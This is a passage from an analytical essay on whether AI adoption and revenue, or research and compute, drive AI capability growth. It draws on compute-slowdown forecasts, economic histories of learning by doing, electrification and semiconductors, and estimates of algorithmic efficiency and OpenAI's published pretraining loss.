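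A more serious problem is that the model treats research as independent of revenue, when researchers need compute to test their ideas. Whitfill and colleagues cite estimates for OpenAI that, after a period of adjustment, imply:

gA ≈ 0.95 × (0.33 × growth in experimental compute + 0.67 × growth in staff)

They also report that OpenAI's staff grew 1.6-fold a year, a rate of 0.47. If experimental compute grows as fast as T, gA is about 0.31 gT + 0.30. In the version with e(Y,C) at 0.5, capability then grows at about 1.0 a year while adoption is rising and about 0.5 once adoption is complete. If the company also stops adding staff, the rate drops to about 0.3.

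Complete adoption therefore cuts the growth rate by about half, rather than about a quarter, once the link between research and compute is included. Slower revenue growth slows growth in compute, which leaves researchers with fewer experiments than they would have had, so algorithms also improve more slowly. AI systems that do research could make up for some of the missing staff, but they would need compute too.

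### Forecasts of a slowdown in compute

Whitfill and colleagues make a stronger assumption in their main forecast, that experimental compute is the only input limiting algorithmic progress. The time horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at steady rates up to 2025, so in their model the two growth rates are proportional. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. If the model also includes staff as an input, halving compute growth cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

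The forecasting model uses OpenAI's own spending projections for future compute, as The Information reported them in September 2025. In these projections, compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028, and then its growth slows. In the model, AI reaches a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person one month in 2033, instead of in 2029 if the past trend continued. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

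The delay is longer at 80% because models reach that level later, so more of the progress towards it has to happen at the slower rate that follows once compute growth slows. The delay is also longer for longer tasks, for the same reason.

The main evidence for the model is its fit to the Llama and Qwen results, where more compute lengthened the time horizon at roughly the same rate in both families. But the gains levelled off somewhat in the largest models. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven. They call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

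Whitfill and colleagues extended a trend in which the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months. On that trend, models would complete one-week tasks with 50% reliability in 2027 or 2028, and the slowdown would delay this by about two years. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have reportedly reached that level in 2026. This suggests that the forecast dates are too late, and that something the forecast leaves out, such as research by AI systems, has been speeding up progress. It doesn't show that compute is unimportant, because developers were adding it quickly. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds that OpenAI's spending on compute has grown threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold.

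The forecasts of the AI Futures Model, which includes the automation of research, depend heavily on when compute stops growing. With one forecaster's settings, an automated coder, meaning an AI that can do all of a leading developer's coding, arrives in 2030. That date moves to 2039 if training and experimental compute stop growing at the start of 2027, but only to March 2031 if they stop growing at the start of 2029.

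In these runs, developers keep all their chips but add no more. The assumed growth in experimental compute is about threefold a year now, slowing to twofold a year by 2030. Two more years of growth would therefore leave researchers with four to nine times as much experimental compute and less progress left to make.

When compute stops growing, the progress that comes from larger training runs, roughly half of the total, ends at once. The other half comes from better algorithms, which researchers can keep finding with the chips they have. But about 70% of the yearly growth in research effort comes from additional experimental compute, and without it algorithmic progress eventually falls to about 30% of its normal pace. Overall progress therefore drops to about half its normal speed, then gradually slows towards 15%.

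If the automated coder is a little over a year away at the normal pace when compute stops growing, most of the remaining work happens at about half speed and takes a little over two years. If it is three years away, the work averages only about a quarter of normal speed and takes twelve years. A later stop helps less with the next stage, which runs from an automated coder to an AI that far exceeds people at all mental work. In the model, this stage normally takes 1.33 years, but it takes about four years if compute stops growing in 2029 and more than five if it stops in 2027.

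Stopping AI progress completely in 2027 would take much more than a plateau in revenue. Each dollar would still buy more computing over time, and developers have already ordered large amounts of capacity. The lenders behind Anthropic's chip lease expect to pay out around $24 billion by summer 2027, as the chips arrive. If customer spending stopped growing tomorrow, those chips would still go into service as long as Anthropic could pay the rent, so training compute would probably keep growing for at least another year.

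## Use and research in earlier technologies

Steam engines, aeroplanes and computers all became much better while their use was spreading and engineers were researching them. Since the 1960s, economists have tried to work out how much of the improvement came from use and how much from research. The same question applies to AI, because its use and its research budgets are also growing together.

### Learning by doing

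In *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed that making things is itself a source of technical progress. One of his examples was the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, which made no new investment for 15 years and still raised its output per hour of work by about 2% a year. He also cited the engineer T. P. Wright, who found in 1936 that the labour needed to build an airframe fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled.

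According to Geanakoplos in *Arrow’s “Learning by Doing” and Complexity Economics*, Arrow concluded that people learn by solving new problems and that repetition alone isn't enough. In Arrow's model, new machines supply those problems, so learning depends on how much a society has invested in total. Training data from everyday use similarly lose value when users keep asking for the same things.

Young (1993), in *Invention and Bounded Learning by Doing*, argues that there is only a finite amount to learn about any one technology. People have always made things, so if practice could raise productivity without limit, progress should have been fairly steady throughout history, but it stalled for long periods. For example, Europeans spent millennia using a harness that choked their horses, until the Avars brought a better one in the sixth century.

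Young also points out that most inventions start worse than what they replace. James Watt's steam engine of 1765 was at first used mainly to pump water out of mines. It became a general source of power only after John Wilkinson found a way to bore cylinders to fit their pistons and William Murdock's gears turned the up-and-down motion into rotation. In 1869, waterwheels and turbines still supplied 48.2% of the power in American manufacturing.

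In Young's model, inventors add new products and practice gradually brings each one to its full productivity. If markets are small or research is expensive, nobody invents, and growth stops once existing products reach full productivity. If markets are very large or research is cheap, invention outpaces practice, and subsidising inventors doesn't raise long-run growth. Between these extremes, both invention and practice limit growth.

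Today's gap between what AI models can do and what firms use them for resembles the large-market case, but in that case inventors keep working. If they stopped, practice would eventually exhaust the gains from what they had already invented. *A Bayesian Learning Model Fitted to a Variety of Empirical Learning Curves* (Jovanovic, 1995) also treats invention as the source of long-run growth, although it notes that practice has raised productivity several-fold in some activities. *Learning from 'Learning by Doing'* (Solow, 1997) combines the two, with practice steadily reducing the labour needed per unit and occasional innovations cutting it in a single step.

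### General-purpose technologies

The theory closest to the claim about AI comes from Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?* (1995). A general-purpose technology is one that many industries use, that has a lot of room to improve, and that makes its users' own research more productive.

Some inventors improve a core technology, such as the computer chip. Others work in the industries that use it and invent applications, such as digital hearing aids or engine controls. A better chip makes more applications worth inventing, and each new application enlarges the market for chips, which makes improving chips more profitable.

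If doubling a chip's speed costs $100 million in research and earns the chipmaker $10 million from each application, the research loses money with five applications and makes money with twenty. Wider use therefore gives the chipmaker a reason to do the research, but the chipmaker still has to do it, and it has to succeed. If the next doubling costs $300 million, it loses money even with twenty applications.

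Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expect companies to do too little of this research. The chipmaker pays the full cost but gets only part of the benefit. A customer who invents an application gives the chipmaker more reason to improve its chips, which helps other customers, but the inventor ignores that benefit. AI developers avoid some of this problem by building their own applications, including coding agents.

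The theory supports the claim that use makes further research worth paying for, but it gives no reason to think that use can replace that research.

### Wright's law and its identification problem

Economists turned Wright's observation about aeroplanes into a general formula:

cost = a × Q^(−w)

Q is cumulative output, a is the cost of the first unit, and w determines how quickly cost falls. Each doubling of output multiplies cost by 2^(−w). Wright's exponent was about one third, which gives a multiplier of 0.79, or a fall of roughly 20% per doubling.

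The formula fits many industries, but a good fit doesn't show that making more of a product lowers its cost. Suppose output grows 20% a year while cost falls 10% a year for unrelated reasons, such as cheaper materials, with both rates compounded continuously. After a long period of steady growth, cumulative output Q also grows 20% a year. Cost then falls 0.5% for every 1% rise in Q, so the fit gives w = 0.5 even though output had no effect on cost.

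The cause of the fall in cost matters once output stops growing. Two industries could have this same record, one because of experience and the other because of outside improvements. If yearly output levels off in both, cumulative output triples over the next ten years. Over those years, cost falls by 42% in the first industry, more slowly each year, and by 63% in the second, at the same rate as before.

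The economist William Nordhaus pointed out in 2014 that causation can also run backwards, because lower prices attract buyers. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, set out his model, which gives:

fitted w = (m + wd) / (d + εm)

On the right, w is the true effect of experience, m is the yearly fall in cost from outside causes, and d is the yearly growth in demand from outside causes. The elasticity ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls 1%. If m is zero, the fit gives the true w. But suppose experience has no effect, m and d are both 10%, and ε is 1. Output then grows 20% a year, half of that growth comes from falling prices, and the fit again gives 0.5.

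The fit of Wright's law to past costs doesn't show which explanation is right. Pueyo (2019), in *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation*, notes that when production grows exponentially, Wright's law is equivalent to a steady fall in cost over time. In a comparison of 62 sets of records, Wright's law performed only marginally better than a simple time trend.

Another approach adds research spending to the formula. Ouassou, Straus and colleagues (2021), in *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization*, explain that leaving it out means attributing all the gains from research to experience. If research and output have always grown together, it is hard to separate their effects in the data, but forecasts will still be accurate as long as both keep growing together. The forecasts may fail if one stops growing, which is the case that matters for anyone who expects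 AI to advance without new research.

AI use and capability have both grown exponentially. Before 2026, leading developers' revenue grew about threefold a year and the time horizon almost fourfold. A curve fitted to these trends would show the horizon rising by about 1.2% for every 1% rise in cumulative revenue, even if revenue had no effect on capability. Computing power and research staff were also growing, and better models attracted more customers. The correlation between use and capability is therefore very weak evidence that more use would raise capability.

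### Factories in the Second World War

To separate the effects of experience and time, researchers need a period when output didn't grow steadily. Lafond and colleagues used American military production during the Second World War. Orders depended much more on events at the front than on prices, and they rose steeply, levelled off and then fell. For example, Ford began producing its M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and reached 400 a month by September. Production dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed per car kept falling.

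The study uses three sets of records. It attributes part of the fall in cost to experience with a product and the rest to a time trend, which represents improvements that would have happened without that experience, such as methods borrowed from other industries.

| Records | Fall in cost per doubling of experience | Share of the total fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14% | 33% |
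| Unit costs of 523 military products | 4% | 60% |
| War Department contract prices | 7% | 54% |

Overall, experience and time contributed about equally to lower costs. This is good evidence that a surge in demand can lower costs, but it doesn't show that practice was responsible. Experience can reflect anything that increased with a product's output, including research and new machinery. Lafond and colleagues could not find monthly research figures for each product. They also cite a 2001 study of Liberty cargo ships by Peter Thompson, who attributed most of the gain in labour productivity to additional capital equipment.

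The contract-price result is the least certain. When Lafond and colleagues allowed each branch of the War Department its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared, though the new estimate was too imprecise to rule out their original figure.

The main limitation of this evidence for AI is that most of these factories produced fixed designs. Boeing had built only 134 of its 6,981 B-17 bombers when it froze the basic design. Practice made the B-17 cheaper to build, but jet aircraft came from a separate line of research. The falling price of a fixed level of AI performance is comparable to the falling cost of the B-17, while progress in capabilities is more like the move to jets.

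### Progress before the first sale

Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, studied 13 technologies that became much better or cheaper before anyone produced them commercially. Production experience could not explain these gains. Funk and Magee attribute them to research and development, which created new materials, changed processes and made features smaller.

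Funk and Magee's cases show that a technology can improve rapidly before it has customers. But the two chose technologies that had improved, so their study doesn't show how often research succeeds without a market. Funders may also have paid for some of the work in the hope of future sales. After sales begin, the same kinds of research can continue alongside learning from production, and Funk and Magee leave open how much each contributes.

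In a 2000 study of the chemical industry, Sinclair and colleagues found that the link between rising output and falling cost was strongest for products that had their own research projects. High output makes such projects more worthwhile, since saving a cent per kilogram is worth $10,000 on a million kilograms and $1 million on a hundred million. This suggests that use lowered costs largely by giving companies a reason to do research.

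### Electrification

Light bulbs and power stations existed by the early 1880s, but in 1900 firms still showed little sign that electricity was making them more efficient, according to History News Network. Its account draws on *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) by Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove shafts and belts on several floors. Machines had to stand where the belts could reach them. At first, owners replaced the engine with electric power and kept the rest, because it didn't pay to scrap buildings and equipment that still worked. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* reports that electric motors did not reach the halfway point in their spread until the 1920s, when factories were also starting to give each machine its own motor.

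Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build single-storey factories and stop one machine without stopping the rest. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) concludes that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output from the same labour and capital.

Decades of use changed factories much more than they changed the motor. Nikola Tesla patented an alternating-current motor in 1888, and factories in the 1920s still used motors based on the same principle. Electrification is therefore a good precedent for Mollick's ten years of disruption, but a poor one for the claim that use improves the core technology.

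Lighting offers more support for that claim, because sales helped pay for research. General Electric opened a research laboratory in 1900, and about ten years later William Coolidge found a way there to make tungsten into flexible wire. Tungsten filaments gave about three times as much light as carbon filaments from the same electricity.

The comparison with AI has two main weaknesses. By 1900 a large motor already turned most of its electricity into motion, so even a perfect motor would have done little more, whereas AI models still have a lot of room to improve. Firms can also use AI on computers they already own, so adoption may take much less time. David later defended the parallel between electricity and computers against sceptics. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, find the two eras similar in several ways, but judge that electricity was more broadly adopted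 and that information technology was the more revolutionary technology. They also point to the steep and continuing fall in the price of information technology.

### Semiconductors

Much of that fall in price came from better chips. Telephone revenue paid for the first step, the invention of the transistor at AT&T's Bell Labs in 1947. In the early 1960s American missile and space programmes bought most integrated circuits, which were still too expensive for ordinary products. Sales of computers, phones and games consoles later paid for most chip research.

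The industry needed growing sales because each improvement took more research than the last. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of transistors on a chip every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. American chip companies have recently spent close to a fifth of their revenue on research and development.

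Customers sometimes paid for research directly. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to put about €1.4 billion into research at ASML, a Dutch company that makes machines for printing circuits on chips. Much of the money was for printing with extreme ultraviolet light, a method that reached mass production around 2019. The three chipmakers also bought shares in ASML, so they stood to gain from its success as well as from better machines. This reduced the problem that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg describe, in which each side waits for the other to invest.

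Until about 2004, chipmakers could easily speed up processors by shrinking the transistors. Smaller transistors switched faster and ran at a lower voltage, so a chip could do more work without getting hotter. Eventually chipmakers could not lower the voltage much further without too much current leaking through the transistors. Intel cancelled its next high-speed processors in 2004 and turned to chips with several cores, each able to run its own part of a program.

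Engineers had known about parallel computing for decades, but it is harder to use. If a share p of a program's work can be divided among n cores, Amdahl's law gives the gain:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

When 90% of a program's work can be split across cores, eight cores make the program 4.7 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast.

This history gives some support to the view that developers would get more out of existing AI models if new ones stopped bringing large gains. But the second route was slower. John Hennessy and David Patterson report in their textbook *Computer Architecture* that processor performance on standard tests rose 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, 23% a year from 2003 to 2011, and 12% a year from 2011 to 2015. Multi-core chips still depended on new research, because smaller transistors made room for the extra cores.

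Semiconductors are the best precedent for paying for progress out of revenue, but chipmakers could predict the results of their research more reliably than AI developers can. They knew from physics roughly how a smaller transistor would perform, so they could plan several generations ahead. AI developers can estimate how well a larger model will predict text, but they are much less able to estimate which new tasks it will be able to do. AI developers' rivals also catch up quickly. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI released o1, while a competing chipmaker needs years and billions of dollars to build a factory. AI developers may therefore have less time than chipmakers to earn back what they spend on research.

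### Expert systems

AI has already had one commercial boom that did not lead to the next advance. The boom was in expert systems, which are programs that apply hand-written rules such as "if the patient has this symptom and this test result, suspect this infection". Engineers wrote the rules by interviewing specialists. In 1980 the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) began using an expert system called XCON to choose parts that would work together in each customer's order. By 1986 XCON had processed about 80,000 orders and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year.

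Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* describes how the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. The chemical company DuPont alone used about 100 expert systems. The boom ended soon afterwards, as many companies failed to deliver what they had promised.

Commercial success brought money and led to better tools, including "shells", reusable programs to which engineers could add rules for a new subject. But it didn't lead to a much better way of acquiring knowledge. Elliot Soloway and colleagues reported in 1987 that XCON had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year. Engineers had to make these changes themselves and check that new rules didn't conflict with old ones. Little of this work helped people building systems for other subjects, since a rule about disk drives is useless in medicine.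 Wider use added rules to maintain but didn't make expert systems more capable in general.

The next major advance came from another line of research. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential paper on backpropagation, a way to train neural networks from examples. Developers still use it to train language models. Neural networks had few commercial uses for many years, and much of the research took place in universities. In 2012 a team at the University of Toronto used a neural network to win a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The team trained it on two graphics cards made for video games, so commercial demand for a different technology did help.

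Language models avoid the main weakness of expert systems. They learn from data, so nobody has to write every rule, and a better training method can improve their work in many fields at once. Developers can also train them on records of their use. Skill files are more like expert systems, since they also depend on specialists writing down what they know and may be of little use outside the firm that wrote them.

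## Where the main AI advances since 2017 came from

Since overtaking expert systems, neural networks have advanced through a few large steps and many small ones. The table covers seven of the main advances in language models. An input counts as decisive if the others were already available and the advance came once developers added it. Identifying the decisive input takes some judgment, because most of the advances needed both an idea and enough computing power to try it.

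| Advance | Decisive input | Main evidence | What use contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | research idea | it beat older networks with little computing | nothing direct |
| Scaling up, 2019–2020 | compute | GPT-3 was over 100 times larger than GPT-2, with nearly the same design | almost nothing |
| Compute-optimal training, 2022 | research finding | a model beat one four times its size on the same compute | nothing direct |
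| Training on human preferences, 2022 | research idea | people preferred a small model trained this way to one over 100 times larger | many of the practice prompts |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | research idea, then compute | o3 far outscored GPT-4o with about the same pretraining loss | the first prompting trick |
| Trained agents, 2024–2026 | research and compute | large gains from practice on simulated tasks | feedback on what users want |
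| Faster pretraining, 2026 | research and compute, in unknown shares | OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply | part of the money |

Use was not decisive for any of the seven. Its largest direct contribution was to training on human preferences.

### From the transformer to trained agents

Before 2017, most language systems ran on recurrent networks, usually LSTMs. These read text one word at a time, and each step depended on the last, so developers could not easily spread the work over many chips. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), eight researchers, most of them at Google, described the transformer, which processes all the words of a training text at once and relates each word to the others. They trained the larger of their two models in three and a half days on eight chips, using a public collection of translated sentences. The experiment needed no data from users of Google's popular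 translation service.

OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and could pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. In January of that year, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had reported that prediction error falls predictably as models, data and compute grow, which made such a large training run less risky. OpenAI had no commercial product to pay for the run, but Microsoft had invested $1 billion in the company in 2019.

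Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers to use most of any extra compute on larger models and relatively little on more text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed through training runs that model size and the amount of text should instead grow in equal proportion. To test the rule, they trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter as many adjustable values but was trained on nearly five times as much text. It scored about 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60%.

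Training on human preferences began in 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having a person compare about 900 pairs of video clips. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3. Contractors ranked the model's answers, a second model learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning trained GPT-3 to give answers that the second model rated highly. For the largest version, this took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. Customers trying out earlier versions wrote most of the prompts, so customer use did supply data. But OpenAI had paid contractors to write the prompts for the first version, and it could have paid them to write more.

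Reasoning models grew out of a trick that users found, but most of the gain came from training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. They had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. On those three, separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models fitted best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast.

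The timing at individual companies supports this explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's comment thread begun in 2024, points out that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models alone. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused both changes, each company accelerated once, when it adopted the idea. Help from coding agents could instead explain Anthropic's change.

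The evidence on trained agents is thinner, because companies publish little about them. In spring 2023 programmers ran GPT-4 in programs such as AutoGPT, which let it plan and use tools in a loop, but these agents often got stuck repeating the same steps. Agents became much more reliable after developers trained models on long tasks. The Chinese company Moonshot, in its 2025 report on Kimi K2, describes generating practice data with more than 20,000 invented tools. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including simulated tasks for reinforcement learning. Developers learn from users which tasks matter, but models do most of their practice in simulation.

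### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Between these large steps, developers made many smaller improvements to their methods and data. Researchers measure the combined effect by how much less training compute a given capability takes each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes two direct ways to do this. Researchers can look for later models that reach the same capability with less compute, or see how much capability rises when compute is fixed. Epoch AI makes the second kind of comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. Both took about the same compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b did much better on MMLU. Converting that improvement into compute, using the usual relation between compute and MMLU scores, gives an efficiency gain of two- to fivefold a year.

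The first well-known estimate of algorithmic progress came from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the Toronto network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, fell 44-fold in seven years. They also estimated that effective compute in the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million-fold from 2012 to 2018, combining a 25-fold gain from better algorithms with a 300,000-fold increase in computing.

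Anson Ho and colleagues did the same for language models in 2024, using a statistical model of hundreds of past systems. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year.

That estimate covers pretraining only. Whitfill and colleagues include post-training by starting from METR's time horizon. Rearranging the earlier equation for capability growth, with the same elasticity for algorithms and compute, gives:

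gA = gC / e(C,T) − gT

Here gA, gC and gT are the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency, capability and compute. Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months (gC = 1.19), compute grows fourfold a year (gT = 1.39), and the elasticity is 0.454. Then gA is about 1.23, which means algorithmic efficiency grows 3.4-fold a year, close to the published figure of 3.5. This result depends heavily on the elasticity. An elasticity of 0.6 would give 1.8-fold growth a year, and 0.35 would give more than sevenfold. Whitfill and colleagues urge caution because their elasticity comes from only two families of models.

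Ho's own best guess in 2026, again for all training, was tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. Ho based this judgment on many studies and says it might change from day to day.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained old and new designs side by side and found that the gain from the new designs depends on how much compute a developer uses. The table gives their rates as summarised in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

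| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7-fold | image recognition, 2012–2019 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | about 3-fold | pretraining of language models |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | all training, measured by time horizon |
| Epoch AI (Ho, 2026) | 10-fold (2 to 50) | all training |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5-fold | pretraining |
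| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | 2.5-fold | pretraining |

A 3-fold gain each year compounds to 27-fold after three years, while a 10-fold gain each year compounds to 1,000-fold.

The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. Gundlach and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that switching to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. Studies of pretraining don't count that gain. Much of the remaining gap comes from scarce data. Developers rarely disclose how much compute they used, and most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so a trend may be estimated from only a handful of models. The 2024 study also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could reduce the estimated growth rate by a factor of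 up to nine.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three figures for efficiency gains, each about three- to fourfold a year, and remarks on how well they agree. One is the eight-month halving time, and another comes from the falling prices of open models. These two measure different things, though, and the third figure is a guess by Dario Amodei. Efficiency has probably been rising several-fold a year, but nobody can say much more than that with confidence.

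### Better text or better models

"Algorithmic efficiency" is a slightly misleading name, because better data raise it too. Patel and Han (2026) separated the effects of data and model-building methods by experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text. They trained models on many combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better text gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain, for a combined gain of 44-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year.

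Developers improved the training text by collecting more of it and filtering it better, neither of which requires a model to have customers. A 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later collections draw on the whole web, and developers train a program to predict which pages will help a model.

Existing models also contribute by writing training text for their successors. Ho's example is DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance with about 3% of the compute. A developer can use today's models this way to build better ones without selling anything.

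The experiments used little compute, which probably exaggerates the value of clean text. Patel and Han note that a large model can train on a lot of poor text without harm because it has spare capacity that a small model lacks. They also think the main benefit of research on model design was that it allowed developers to use more compute at all, rather than that it improved efficiency. Very large training runs tend to fail because the numbers inside the model grow out of control or the chips run out of memory, and much of the research went into preventing this.

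### Gains that appear only in large models

Gundlach and colleagues compared LSTMs with transformers of up to 29 million adjustable values, which is tiny by current standards. They also removed newer features from a modern transformer to measure how much compute each one saved. Most saved less than half of the compute. Together, all the features and the switch from the LSTM gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold, but small improvements overlap.

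The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, by contrast, grew with compute. An LSTM needed about 8 times the compute to match a weak transformer and 29 times to match a better one. Extrapolating this trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a factor of 352. Compute-optimal training contributes a factor of 3.7 and everything else 2.6, for a total of about 3,360 when multiplied together. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and compute-optimal training account for 88% of that total.

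A developer can therefore appear to make steady algorithmic progress without inventing anything. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains the same kind of transformer every year, each time with about four times as much compute. The company's algorithmic efficiency rises 63% a year when measured against the LSTM but stays the same when measured against an ordinary transformer.

If models stop getting larger, efficiency might grow about 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, doubling every 20 months instead of every nine. The slower rate is only a rough guide, because it describes what a decade of research did for small models. A company with a fixed but enormous stock of chips could still discover designs that are more efficient at that scale. But the advantage of existing designs over older ones would stop growing, which would add to the slowdown that forecasters already expect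 when compute levels off.

New ideas would also be harder to recognise. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which saves memory. Researchers tested it in 2019 mostly on small models, which had memory to spare, and its value became clear only as models grew. In Josephson's tests on a small version of GPT-2, three improvements that work at any model size gave a combined 3.5-fold gain. He estimates the transformer's gain in large models at 10- to 50-fold.

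Josephson considers the objection that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He replies that what leading companies call a small experiment may now occupy hundreds of advanced chips. DeepSeek-V3 provides evidence for both sides. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, against 30.8 million on better chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Good methods can therefore make up for a lot of missing hardware, but the methods that helped most work best in large models.

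The weakest point in this evidence is the extrapolation. Ho notes that the experiments stop about five orders of magnitude below the scale the results refer to. An LSTM tuned as carefully as transformers have been might also have closed some of the gap. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the finding as only weak evidence that past progress is a poor guide to the future. Davidson thinks progress might be much slower without larger training runs, but counts the fact that METR foresaw no bottleneck at Anthropic as evidence against this.

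### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its base models since GPT-3.5, a measurement that developers usually keep secret (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). Cotra and Denain (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026) count 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate a model's loss. The model reads the start of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next, and averages the results over the whole text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

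overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. The last column of the table converts each loss into the typical probability of the right token, which is e raised to the power of minus the loss.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
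| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the record of loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Under the usual scaling formula, each tenfold increase in effective compute lowers loss by less than the one before, so steady growth in effective compute should have slowed the decline.

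However, the earlier rate is low partly because OpenAI's pretraining had stalled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. From GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to the model at 0.76, which OpenAI had by autumn 2026, loss fell by about 0.06 a year on average. The rate since February is two to three times that, which looks like a combination of faster progress and catching up.

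gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks catching up could explain most of it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the company's new base model of about March 2026 as the result of two years of research arriving at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used compute that it had not been able to exploit before. Five or six months separate that model from the next large one, and such training runs usually take three or four, so the timing fits. If gw is right, the break in the trend needed no single breakthrough and little help from AI, but it did need a lot of research.

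Raschka points out that the chart doesn't show training compute, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall in loss came from better methods and how much from larger runs. Better harnesses, prompts and skill files can't explain it, and neither can reinforcement learning after pretraining, because none of these change a base model's loss. Wider use of models could have contributed only indirectly, by funding chips, supplying text or speeding up OpenAI's researchers. The steepest pretraining gains in the record therefore came from work that stops when a company relies on the models it already has.

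The measurement has its own weaknesses. The sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts that Ord is right but doesn't rule it out. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort comparisons between models from before and after the change. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer published his company's curve as well. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss falls over time there too, but warns that the measure misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning.

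That omission may explain why Epoch's index shows no break to match the one in OpenAI's losses. METR researchers proposed on 5 December that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Under this hypothesis, a base model can get much better at predicting the next token without getting better at using thousands of tokens to work through a problem.

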